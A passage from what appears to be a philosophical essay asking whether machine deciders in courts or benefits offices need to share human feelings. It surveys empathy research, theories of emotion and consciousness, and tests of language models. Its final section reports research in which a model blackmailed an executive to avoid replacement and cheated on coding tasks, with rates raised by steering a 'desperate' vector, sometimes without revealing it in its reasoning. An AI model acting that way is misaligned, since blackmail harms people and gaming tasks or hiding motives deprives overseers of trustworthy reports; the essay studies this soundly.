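This is the strongest experimental evidence for premise 3, because changing what people felt seems to have changed what they thought someone else felt. Another possible explanation is that the participants, who received the same kind of shocks themselves, assumed that a shock they found mild would be mild for the next person. The placebo would then lower their estimates by dulling their own pain, and naltrexone would raise them by restoring it. A decider who looked at the strength of the current and ignored her own sensations would not have made that mistake.

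Later studies have also failed to reproduce part of the result. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave a similar placebo to 45 people and compared them with 45 others. The placebo reduced people's own pain but had no significant effect on how they rated someone else's. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, a placebo gel numbed one hand without lowering empathy for pictures of other people's injuries to the same hand. In *The influence of EEG oscillations, heart rate variability changes, and personality*, a placebo again left ratings of other people's pain about the same, though it may have made that pain slightly less unpleasant to witness. By contrast, *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that relieving people's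 pain by hypnosis weakened their brains' responses to pain in others. Any effect of one's own pain on judgements of other people's is probably smaller and less reliable than Rütgen's experiments suggested.

### People who have never felt pain

The few people born unable to feel physical pain are the closest human parallel to a machine that has to judge a feeling it has never had. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) reports that none of the twelve patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied heat of 50°C.

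First the patients read descriptions of painful situations, such as having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic or getting a mosquito bite, and rated how much each would hurt someone. Their ratings did not differ from those of the comparison group. They were also about as likely as other people to recognise pain in a face. The patients also watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a woman falling on a treadmill, without seeing the victim's expression or hearing any cries. This time they rated the injuries as less painful than the comparison group did, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

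The patients did well when they had a description or a face to go on, and less well when they had only the event. A sentencing hearing provides both a description and a face, since the mother can say what she fears and the judge can watch her say it. A benefits office that receives a form saying "fell from ladder, March" has little more than the event, as with the video clips. Even for the clips, the experiment shows only that the patients gave lower ratings than other viewers, not whose ratings were closer to what the gymnast felt.

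Danziger and two other colleagues then used brain scans to investigate how the patients manage this. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes them as saying they expected the patients' insula and cingulate cortex to respond less than usual to other people's pain, since the patients had never felt any. But according to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, both regions responded in the patients as they did in the comparison group. A person can therefore have this activity, whatever it represents, without ever having been in pain. The British Psychological Society reports that patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, a pattern not found in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that patients were using their imagination to make up for a sensation they could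 not simulate.

In the 2006 study, patients who scored higher on emotional empathy, the tendency to feel what others feel, likewise gave higher ratings of other people's pain. The comparison group showed no such link. This is a reason not to treat these patients as proof that a machine could understand pain without feeling it. They have never felt the pain of a burn, but they do feel emotions, and on average they were as emotionally empathic as other people. Perhaps those emotions help them appreciate pain. Patients who care more about other people may also have paid more attention to them and learned more. The study had only twelve patients, too few to tell these explanations apart.

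The results are still hard to reconcile with premise 3 as it stands, because the patients judged a feeling they could not have. A defender could claim instead that a decider needs some feelings, even if they differ from those of the person it is judging. No experiment on humans can test that claim properly, because nobody has found a person with no feelings.

Danziger also thinks the rest of us resemble his patients more than we suppose. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *COMMENT peut –on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?*, he says that everyone is more or less insensitive to other people's pain, especially when there is no visible injury or expression. Doctors who treat chronic pain therefore have to make an effort to imagine it, because it is more comfortable to deny that the patient is suffering. Having suffered does not guarantee understanding either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates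 Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with such injuries scored lower than healthy participants on questionnaires about taking other people's perspectives and feeling concern for them. Damage to the spinal cord could account for some of the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge who has been through hard times will understand a defendant who is going through them.

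### Imagining and asking

Defenders of judicial empathy usually advise judges to imagine themselves in the other person's position, and most people expect this to work. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people to predict the results of experiments in which some participants were advised to take another person's perspective while making judgements about that person. About 68 per cent predicted that these participants would be more accurate than those who were not.

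Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments and found that adopting another person's perspective did not consistently help people understand that person. Participants tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict which activities or products their spouses would like. Perspective-taking made them somewhat less accurate overall and occasionally more confident. They relied less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their partners' preferences better by assuming that their partners agreed with them.

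In a final experiment, people became more accurate about another person's views by talking to that person, but not by trying to imagine those views. A related review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, also concludes that asking people directly is the most widely effective way to understand them better. A judge who wants to know what a search was like for a schoolgirl should therefore spend less effort imagining it and more getting her to describe it.

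Eyal's experiments tested imagination more than shared feeling. Participants who tried to take someone's perspective may have felt very little, and those in the control group may have taken it without being told to. The experiments therefore can't rule out that a judge who actually shared the mother's dread would understand her better. But they do remove one of the main reasons for believing this, the common belief that imagining ourselves in someone's place helps us understand them.

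Asking also has limits. A defendant may lie about her remorse, and an infant or a murder victim can't answer at all. And the questioner must realise that there is something to ask about.

### Psychopathy and autism

People with strong psychopathic traits are the standard example of what can go wrong when someone understands feelings without sharing them. It would be alarming if such people ran a court, even if they read the defendants accurately. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* cites research that found reduced activity in their amygdala and anterior insula, unusual responses when they imagine other people's pain, and, in one study, higher pain tolerance.

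Their difficulty may be partly one of attention. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested male prisoners and found that those with more psychopathic traits could take another person's perspective when the task called for it, but were less likely to do so when it didn't. This fits Bandes's suggestion that feeling motivates a judge to make the effort to understand someone. The finding also suggests that a procedure that makes a decider consider each person's perspective could provide some of what these prisoners lacked.

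The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She argued that if Hume is right that morality depends on sympathy, autistic people who have trouble empathising should be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths. But many of them have strong consciences. Some describe laboriously working out what other people feel, using observation and explicit rules, so that they can avoid hurting them. Kennett concluded that psychopaths are indifferent to morality because they lack a concern to act on good reasons, as Immanuel Kant's moral theory would suggest, and that someone can have this concern without much empathy.

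On Kennett's account, autistic people are a much more encouraging model for an unfeeling decider. She says they treat other people's feelings as important facts, study to find out what those feelings are, and act on principle. But her account is open to question. Many autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy, so they find it hard to tell what someone feels, yet they become very upset when they realise that the person is suffering. Their concern may come from feeling after all, as Kennett's critics have argued. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has also pointed out that non-autistic people are bad at reading autistic people's emotions.

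If the critics are right, Kennett has not found a person who cares about others without feeling anything for them. The comparison between psychopathic and autistic people still shows that reading other people's feelings easily is a separate capacity from caring about those people. A psychopathic official may read applicants' feelings easily without caring about them, while an autistic official may care about applicants but find their feelings hard to read. Most applicants would rather deal with the autistic official, who can ask them what they feel.

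### What sharing adds

Overall, there is little evidence that sharing a feeling makes people's judgements of it more accurate, at least when they can ask or read a good description. The evidence that sharing affects what people do is somewhat better. In the placebo experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, participants could squeeze a hand grip to spare another person between one and five of six electric shocks. People in the placebo group were less willing to help when the effort would prevent only one shock, but they helped as often as the others when it would prevent more. Across both groups, people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch helped slightly more often (a correlation of 0.22). How painful they thought the shocks were was essentially unrelated to how much they helped (0.01).

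These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, and the first is weak. Still, they suggest that people can recognise how much someone suffers without being moved by it, as the psychopathic prisoners presumably could. Kauppinen thinks that fully grasping something's value also stops us rationalising. For example, a housing officer who knows that moving a dying tenant would be cruel may persuade himself that the tenant is exaggerating, because he wants to close the file before the weekend. If he felt some of the tenant's fear, he would find this harder to believe, so sharing the feeling could change his decision without teaching him any new fact. A program doesn't need this protection because it has no wish to finish early, but its rules or training would still have to make it give weight to the tenant's distress.

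Bailey's humane understanding is harder to replace. Two judges might give the mother the same sentence for the same reasons, although only one understood first-hand why she was so afraid. If Bailey is right that people need others to understand them in this way, the mother has lost something by coming before the other judge. But that loss does not affect her sentence or give her grounds for appeal.

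## What would a machine need in order to share a feeling?

Premise 4 of the argument against machine deciders is that only a being with experiences can share a feeling. Premise 5, read as a permanent claim, is that no machine could ever have experiences. Premise 4 looks true by definition, since a feeling is something felt. But some scientists use "fear" for a state that makes an animal freeze, watch for exits and avoid the place afterwards, whether or not the animal is conscious of it. A machine might enter a similar state because a person was in one, and someone could call that sharing. Both premises therefore depend on what an emotion is.

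### Storms and calculators

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Many people similarly think that a program could model the mother's dread down to her pulse without anything in the computer feeling dread.

The usual reply is that simulating some things, such as a pocket calculator, does produce the real thing. A contributor to the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* mentions programs that imitate an old Atari console, which let you really play the game without the console. According to another comment, consciousness may be more like thinking than like weather, but nobody has yet made a compelling case for this.

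The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation of something is certain to produce it only if computation is enough to produce it. Addition meets this condition because it is a computation, but rain and digestion don't, because they involve water and food. Chess is closer to addition because intelligence depends largely on what a system does, and Seth accepts that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence.

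Some defenders of simulated minds answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth points out that this assumes a simulated person can feel, which is the point in dispute.

### What kind of thing is fear?

William James gave the classic bodily answer in 1884. He thought an emotion is our awareness of what the body is doing, so we are afraid because we tremble, not the other way round. If we imagine fear without the racing heart, shallow breath and weak knees, he argued, only a cold judgement that something is dangerous remains. A 1988 study by Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues challenges a simple version of this theory, because people with spinal cord injuries still reported intense emotions although they felt much less of their bodies.

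Seth defends a subtler version, in which the brain constantly guesses at the causes of signals from inside the body, mainly to keep the body within the limits it can survive. On his account, emotional experiences feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation, whereas visual experiences mostly represent the world around us.

If James or Seth is right, fear resembles the storm. A program can calculate a heart rate but has no heart to feel, so a machine would need a body whose condition it could sense in order to share the mother's dread. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) claims that nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system, because it has to grow. Its main reason is that ours is the product of more than three billion years of evolution. That explains how humans came to feel fear, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. The fact that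 an organ grows naturally also doesn't rule out an artificial one that does the same job, since artificial hearts can pump blood.

Appraisal theories, developed by the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, explain emotions by what an event means to the person. According to Lazarus, we assess whether an event affects our goals, whether it helps or harms them, who is to blame, and whether we can cope. The mother finds that what she cares about most is at risk, that she has only herself to blame, and that somebody else will decide. Dread and guilt follow from that assessment. If she learned that her sister could take the children, her dread would ease even though nothing else in her situation had changed.

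A program can go through such a list of questions. In 1988 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a scheme that sorts emotions by what they evaluate, such as events, actions or objects, and programmers have used it to give software characters emotions of a sort. The programs really do calculate these evaluations. But the mother judges that losing her children would be terrible *for her*, and it is much less clear that anything could be terrible for a sentencing program. Its designers can store a goal in it and have it report threats to that goal, but the program is no worse off if the goal fails. Appraisal theorists also disagree about whether the evaluation is the emotion or only causes it. If the evaluation is only a cause, a machine could carry it out perfectly and feel nothing.

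A third group of theories identifies an emotion with its function. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that emotional states share features that researchers can look for even in flies. These states vary in strength, are positive or negative, outlast their trigger, and affect how the animal responds to other things. Anderson and Adolphs leave aside whether a fly consciously feels anything. On this account fear resembles the calculation, and premise 4 is false, because a machine with no experiences could be in a fear-like state caused by a person's fear.

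Defenders of premise 4 will reasonably object that they meant something else by sharing. Someone who wants a judge to feel some of the mother's dread wants it to feel like something to the judge, not just to make the judge jumpy for an hour and avoid the courtroom afterwards. A functional theory of emotion can meet that demand only if consciousness is also a matter of function.

### Does the material matter?

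Functionalists think a machine could have feelings if its parts did the same jobs as the parts of a brain. The best-known argument for their view is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a frightened woman's brain cells, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. She therefore behaves as before and still says she is frightened. It would be odd if the first chip removed her fear, and no later chip seems more likely to. If her fear remains after every cell has been replaced, then silicon can support fear.

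The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If experience depends on living cells, the woman's fear would fade during the operation, and she might not notice. Seth adds that the operation is probably impossible. Nitric oxide, which brain cells use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some brain cells also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful molecules, and a chip has no such molecules to clear.

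These examples show that what a brain cell does is hard to separate from what keeps it alive, but not that fear depends on all of this biological activity. A car needs oil to run, but a route planner can ignore the oil and still get the journey right. Seth thinks it is short-sighted to treat so much biological activity as background to computation. He admits that his objections do not disprove functionalism. They do more to remove a reason for believing it than to give a reason for believing the opposite.

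Seth's argument depends on biological naturalism, which in his version holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself. Seth argues that the brain's predictions about the body are part of this same process of staying alive, so an organism's experience is tied to its metabolism at every level. An ordinary computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, and its continued existence doesn't depend on what it computes.

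Even if Seth is right, the permanent form of premise 5 does not follow. He does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. His argument would rule out consciousness in software on conventional computers, but not in a machine that was in some relevant sense alive.

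Seth's critics doubt that consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. One holds that familiar kinds of computers lack some general capacity that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism or do not organise themselves. An engineer could in principle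 answer that objection by building a machine with the missing capacity.

It is also difficult to argue from the cases we know that consciousness requires life. Every being we are confident is conscious is alive, but every one is also made largely of carbon compounds, and Seth does not think carbon is essential. Anyone making this argument has to explain why being alive matters and being made of carbon is a coincidence. Seth's account of bodily regulation is a serious attempt to do so, and it works better for emotions like fear than for experiences like seeing blue.

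### Looking for signs of consciousness

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have proposed a way to assess particular machines while this dispute goes on, first in 2023 and most recently in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Researchers take scientific theories of consciousness, derive from each the features a conscious system should have, and check whether the machine has them. They look mainly at how the machine works, because a machine can imitate the behaviour of a conscious being.

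According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a limited central store makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so researchers would look for such a store. In higher-order theories, a system is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, and in attention schema theory, only if it has a model of its own attention. Finding such a feature in a machine would be evidence that it is conscious, but not proof. The 2023 report found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the features on its list. Anyone who accepts the report's working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness therefore has little reason to believe the permanent version of premise 5.

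*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a 2026 commentary on the method, expresses the reasoning as a formula. Let C mean that a machine is conscious and I that it has some indicator. Then

P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that we first give a machine a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 9. If we then find that it has an indicator four times as common in conscious machines as in unconscious ones, the odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If the indicator is equally common in both, the odds don't change. Nobody knows whether the right figure is four or one. To check, we would need a set of machines that we already knew to be conscious or unconscious, and we don't have one. Evidence from people and animals helps only if the indicator means the same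 thing in a machine.

In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel expects this uncertainty to last. He thinks advanced AI might become as richly conscious as ordinary people within five to thirty years, but that experts do not know whether it will. A court that waited for the answer before deciding whether to use a machine might wait a long time.

Even a machine that has experiences might not be able to share a feeling. The theories behind the indicators mostly concern perception, attention and thought, and a system could have visual experiences without minding anything that happened to it. It would have experiences, as premise 4 requires, but it could no more share the mother's dread than a program with no experiences could.

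### Two arguments that machines cannot empathise

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues in The Conversation that AI systems cannot empathise. Her three conditions for empathy resemble de Vignemont and Jacob's, but don't explicitly require caring. Her first condition, congruence, requires the empathiser to feel what the other person feels. She says machines fail it because they don't know what it is like to feel anything, so the other two conditions don't arise.

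Given her definition, the conclusion follows from premise 5, that machines feel nothing, but she doesn't argue for that premise. It may well be true of the systems she has in mind, which recognise emotions from faces, voices and words and produce suitable replies. The definition doesn't prevent a different machine from meeting it.

She compares such systems to psychopaths, who can recognise emotions and imitate empathy to manipulate people. But she also notes that psychopaths choose their own purposes, while designers choose a machine's. This difference matters a lot, because a psychopathic judge alarms people by combining insight into others with selfish aims and no concern for others that would restrain those aims. A sentencing program without feelings has no selfish aims unless somebody gives it some, so the danger comes from whoever built it or pays for it.

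Misselhorn's argument also supports only part of the case against machine deciders. In her chapter in *Empathy's Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art* (ed. Petraschka and Werner, 2024), she writes that empathy offers a route to morality and makes us more sensitive to other people's claims, but she does not assume that the moral point of view requires it. So she could consistently accept premises 3 to 5 and reject premise 2.

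Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that machines cannot replace human empathy in health care, and that better engineering will not change this. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) cites them among those who hold that in psychotherapy or long-term illness, patients must perceive that a carer understands and respects their experience, and that the carer really wants to help because he or she thinks and feels that their well-being matters in itself. According to a later summary reproduced in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, emotional intelligence resists mechanisation because emotions have biological roots and a machine's simulation of them is strategic.

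The first reason depends on something like biological naturalism. Human emotions have biological roots, but that doesn't show that machines can't have emotions, since human arithmetic has biological roots too and calculators can add. According to the summary, more than the biochemical material is at issue, so the argument seems to depend largely on the second reason. That reason concerns a machine that displays sympathy because the display serves some goal, and a patient would be right to find that hollow. But it assumes that a machine's concern could only be a display. If someone built a machine that was actually concerned, its kind words would be no more strategic than a nurse's.

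*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that such arguments hold machines to a higher standard than health care normally uses. Medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an AI system could plausibly do both. The objection is fair for a triage service but weaker for a patient who has been ill for years and wants somebody to care whether she gets better, because a system that meets this definition may still not care.

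### Machines with something to lose

Both the bodily theories and the appraisal theories suggest that a machine would need a stake in what happens. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose to give it one. They complain that engineers define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have a goal of their own, homeostasis, which means keeping temperature, energy and so on within survivable limits. Damasio regards feelings as the mind's expression of how well this is going. Man and Damasio want to build robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout, so that the robots have to look after themselves. They expect such robots to have an equivalent of feeling.

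Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the idea to other people in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They worry that a machine with only cognitive empathy would behave like a sociopath, since it could work out what hurts people but would have no reason to avoid hurting them. They propose making the machine vulnerable, then building its empathy on that vulnerability.

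The proposal gets around part of Searle's objection, because a real robot loses power when its battery runs down, while a program that models the robot's battery has no battery to run down. But this doesn't settle whether the robot minds. Plenty of phones monitor their batteries and save power when they run low, and few people think that phones suffer. Seth would say that the robot still doesn't continually produce itself as a cell does, so he could accept the direction Man and Damasio are taking but think they haven't gone far enough. A functionalist could argue that the soft body is unnecessary because the right program would do as well.

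Self-preservation is also a problematic requirement for a judge, because a machine that needs to protect itself might come to prefer whichever sentence causes it the least trouble.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Researchers have explored the idea of vulnerable machines in small computer models. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based their model on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. The model has two simulated agents, a Possessor that can reach food and a Partner that cannot.

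Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every time step, High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, and it stays there until the agent eats. The Possessor can either eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends. A Partner that starts out High and never gets food therefore lasts about twenty steps on average.

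The Possessor learns by trial and error to increase its rewards, which depend on a quantity called drive. Drive measures how far an agent is from the state it should be in:

D = −ln P\*(s)

Here s is the agent's energy state, and P\* is how strongly the design favours that state, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. Drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The reward at each step is proportional to the fall in drive since the step before, so a hungry Possessor gains about 2.94 units by eating the food and nothing by passing it.

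Yoshida and Man compared four versions. In the first, the Possessor had only its own drive. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, affective empathy, it could not observe the Partner's energy, but its drive became

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

so that feeding a hungry Partner was worth about 1.47 units, half as much as feeding itself. The fourth version combined the observation with the coupling.

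Only the two coupled versions learned to keep both agents alive for long. A Possessor that could see the Partner starving but wasn't coupled to it rarely helped. With coupling alone, the Possessor passed food very often, probably because it couldn't tell when the Partner needed it. When it could also see the Partner's state, it passed food more selectively. The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and in a larger space where both agents could move and either might have an accident. In one run in the larger space, an agent fetched food for a partner that had become too weak to move, and the partner recovered.

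In these versions the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then made the Possessor infer that level from an "expression", a set of five numbers that each agent displayed and that depended on its energy. Since the Possessor knew its own energy, it learned to read its own expressions and applied the same reading to the Partner's. The table gives the average number of steps a pair survived on the row of squares.

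| How the Possessor used the Partner's inferred energy | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| In its own drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Learning made a clear difference when the Possessor used the Partner's energy in both ways. With coupling alone, the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, coupling helped even when the Possessor read expressions at random. Yoshida and Man say explaining this will take more work.

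The main result is less surprising than it sounds, because eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that cares only about its own energy, as Yoshida and Man show by analysing the first model. Telling it about the Partner cannot change that. Any reward for the Partner's survival might have produced the sharing, whether or not anyone called it empathy. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), draws the safer conclusion that such agents need some motive beyond their own homeostasis, a requirement that compassion would meet.

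It is also doubtful that the coupled Possessor shares anything in de Vignemont and Jacob's sense. The causal condition holds, because the Partner's need changes the Possessor's drive. But in the version with coupling alone, the Possessor has no information that the change came from the Partner, which makes this case more like emotional contagion. When the Possessor can also observe the Partner, it gets that information from a separate input, but de Vignemont and Jacob required the feeling itself to make the empathiser aware of its source. Nobody claims that these agents feel hunger either, and their energy is only a number in a program.

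The formula for coupled drive has a more basic fault for a court or a housing office. The Possessor counts its own needs twice as heavily as the Partner's, while Harsanyi's impartial observer would weigh everyone's equally. A designer who wanted fair decisions would drop the Possessor's own drive from the sum, which would also remove the self-interest that the coupling was meant to overcome.

### Feeling something else

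Yoshida and Man also assume that both agents express their energy levels in the same way, as members of one species roughly do. An agent can use its own expressions to read another's only if this is true. If a machine's display for a full battery looked like a human grimace, the machine would classify a person in agony as doing well. Engineers could avoid this mistake by training the machine on human expressions instead of its own, but it would then be reading faces by theory, like the super-reasoner Rosanna with her banana, without using its own feelings.

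A machine could be conscious, have emotions, read people correctly, and still not share what they feel. Thomas Nagel, whose definition of consciousness Seth adopts, made a similar point about bats in 1974. There is presumably something it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, but we have no idea what. A machine's inner life might be even stranger to us. The mother's dread involves a home, two particular children, and years with them that she would never get back. If engineers could restore whatever a machine had lost from a backup copy, it is hard to see why its response to loss would resemble grief.

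How much this matters depends on how similar the two feelings have to be. Petraschka and Werner report that the philosopher Amy Coplan requires the empathiser to have the same type of emotion as the other person, though perhaps less intensely, so only jealousy can match jealousy. Misselhorn also requires the same type of feeling, but not every nuance. Both conditions leave open how finely to divide the types. If "feeling bad" counts as a type, a machine that felt bad whenever a defendant did would qualify, even if it could not tell her shame from her fear. Even a childless judge may not qualify if the type is as narrow as "dread of losing one's children".

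A defender of the argument can take a position in between. Human beings have similar bodies, form attachments and know that they will die, so one person's fear is probably a fair guide to another's, even when their lives have differed. On this view, the problem with machines would be that any feelings they have are too unlike ours. Premise 5 then becomes the weaker claim that machines have no experiences sufficiently like the ones they would have to share. Someone could accept this claim without accepting biological naturalism, and a machine that passed every test for consciousness would not refute it.

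The modest premise does not rule out machines permanently, because engineers could try to build one whose feelings resemble ours. A functionalist would expect them to succeed if they reproduced enough of the causes and effects of human dread. But the machine would then need attachments it could really lose, and if it shared each defendant's fear, it would be frightened several times a day in court.

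## What do present AI systems have that resembles empathy?

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write as though they sympathise with their users, although no existing AI system has children it could lose or a heart that races. Companies train these programs on vast amounts of human writing to predict the next piece of text, then train them further to act as helpful assistants. If a user writes that her dog died this morning, the reply will usually offer condolences. A program could do that by imitating the condolences in its training text, so researchers have looked for better evidence of anything resembling empathy.

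Under de Vignemont and Jacob's conditions, a model could share the mother's dread only if it had an affective state of its own that resembled her dread and was caused by it. It would also have to recognise the dread as hers and care about her. Cognitive empathy requires only that the model work out what she feels and why, which is much easier to test.

### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests psychologists had designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The models averaged 81 per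 cent, while people in the tests' original studies averaged 56 per cent. Every model scored above the human average on every test.

| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which action would help someone most in a difficult situation | 78% | 52% |
| What someone in a short scenario feels | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
| How to think about one's own troubles at work | 86% | 56% |
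| How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

The questions for several of these tests are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models did best on the questions about one's own troubles at work, which are under copyright and less widely available. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests. 467 people found them about as hard overall as the originals, and other volunteers judged that 88 per cent of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original one.

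The human scores came from students, university staff and online workers, so the models might not do better than an experienced probation officer. The tests also give little evidence of how well a model can identify what a particular person feels. Alfonso is fictional, and the answer key for his question comes from appraisal theory, which predicts what people typically feel in a given situation. A model that can predict what defendants typically fear would still need information about the individual defendant.

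Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions, which they call cognitive empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that language models were strong on cognitive empathy, but the models scored significantly below people on affective empathy. The low scores are hard to interpret because psychologists usually measure affective empathy by asking people about their own reactions, and a model's answers to such questions may depend mainly on how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

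A model may also recognise an emotion without using that information. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it replied to people describing emotional experiences. The researchers could identify the category of emotion from the model's middle layers 63.6 per cent of the time, but its replies only partly preserved that information, and the loss was greatest for negative emotions. This loss isn't always a fault, since a frightened person may want a calm reply, as Bloom's uncle did. But it would be a serious fault if a program in a benefits office registered an applicant's distress and then ignored it in its decision.

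### Emotion representations inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for something like emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list through a series of layers before it predicts the next piece. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion without using the word itself. They then calculated

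v(e) = a(e) − a

where a(e) is the average of the activations in the stories about emotion e, and a is the average across all the emotions. The result, v(e), is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes, say, fear from the other emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

These vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, most of all just before the reply. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the model was responding to his situation rather than his mood. Hoffman's adult also responds to the situation when feeling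 sad at the sight of a gravely ill child playing happily.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations or subtracting them, a technique called steering. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding a little "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it.

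Sometimes the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. If a court used such a system, the judge could not rule out this kind of influence just by reading the system's reasons.

Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything, and people who say it merely simulates emotion are right if that is all they mean. But changing the vectors changes what the model does, so there is something behind its emotional language. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", and stress that this does not imply any subjective experience.

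The vectors have several of the features that Anderson and Adolphs look for in flies. They vary in strength, divide broadly into positive and negative, and affect how the model handles quite different tasks. But they don't clearly outlast their triggers. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words. The researchers trained a detector to find a more lasting state. It worked on dialogues they had generated for the purpose, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion. A model can look back at the whole earlier conversation, so it may be able to keep answering as if it were sad without staying sad. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this difference from human emotion matters.

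Another reason not to treat the vectors as the model's own feelings is that the same "afraid" vector becomes active for the assistant, the user and a character in a story. Similarly, a novelist can draw on her idea of desperation to write about a desperate man without being desperate herself. The comparison is imperfect because the model also acts as the character it is writing. If the assistant character decides to send a threatening email and the model has access to an email account, somebody receives the threat. The experiments weren't designed to settle the dispute about consciousness, so they don't show whether anything in the model feels desperate at that moment.

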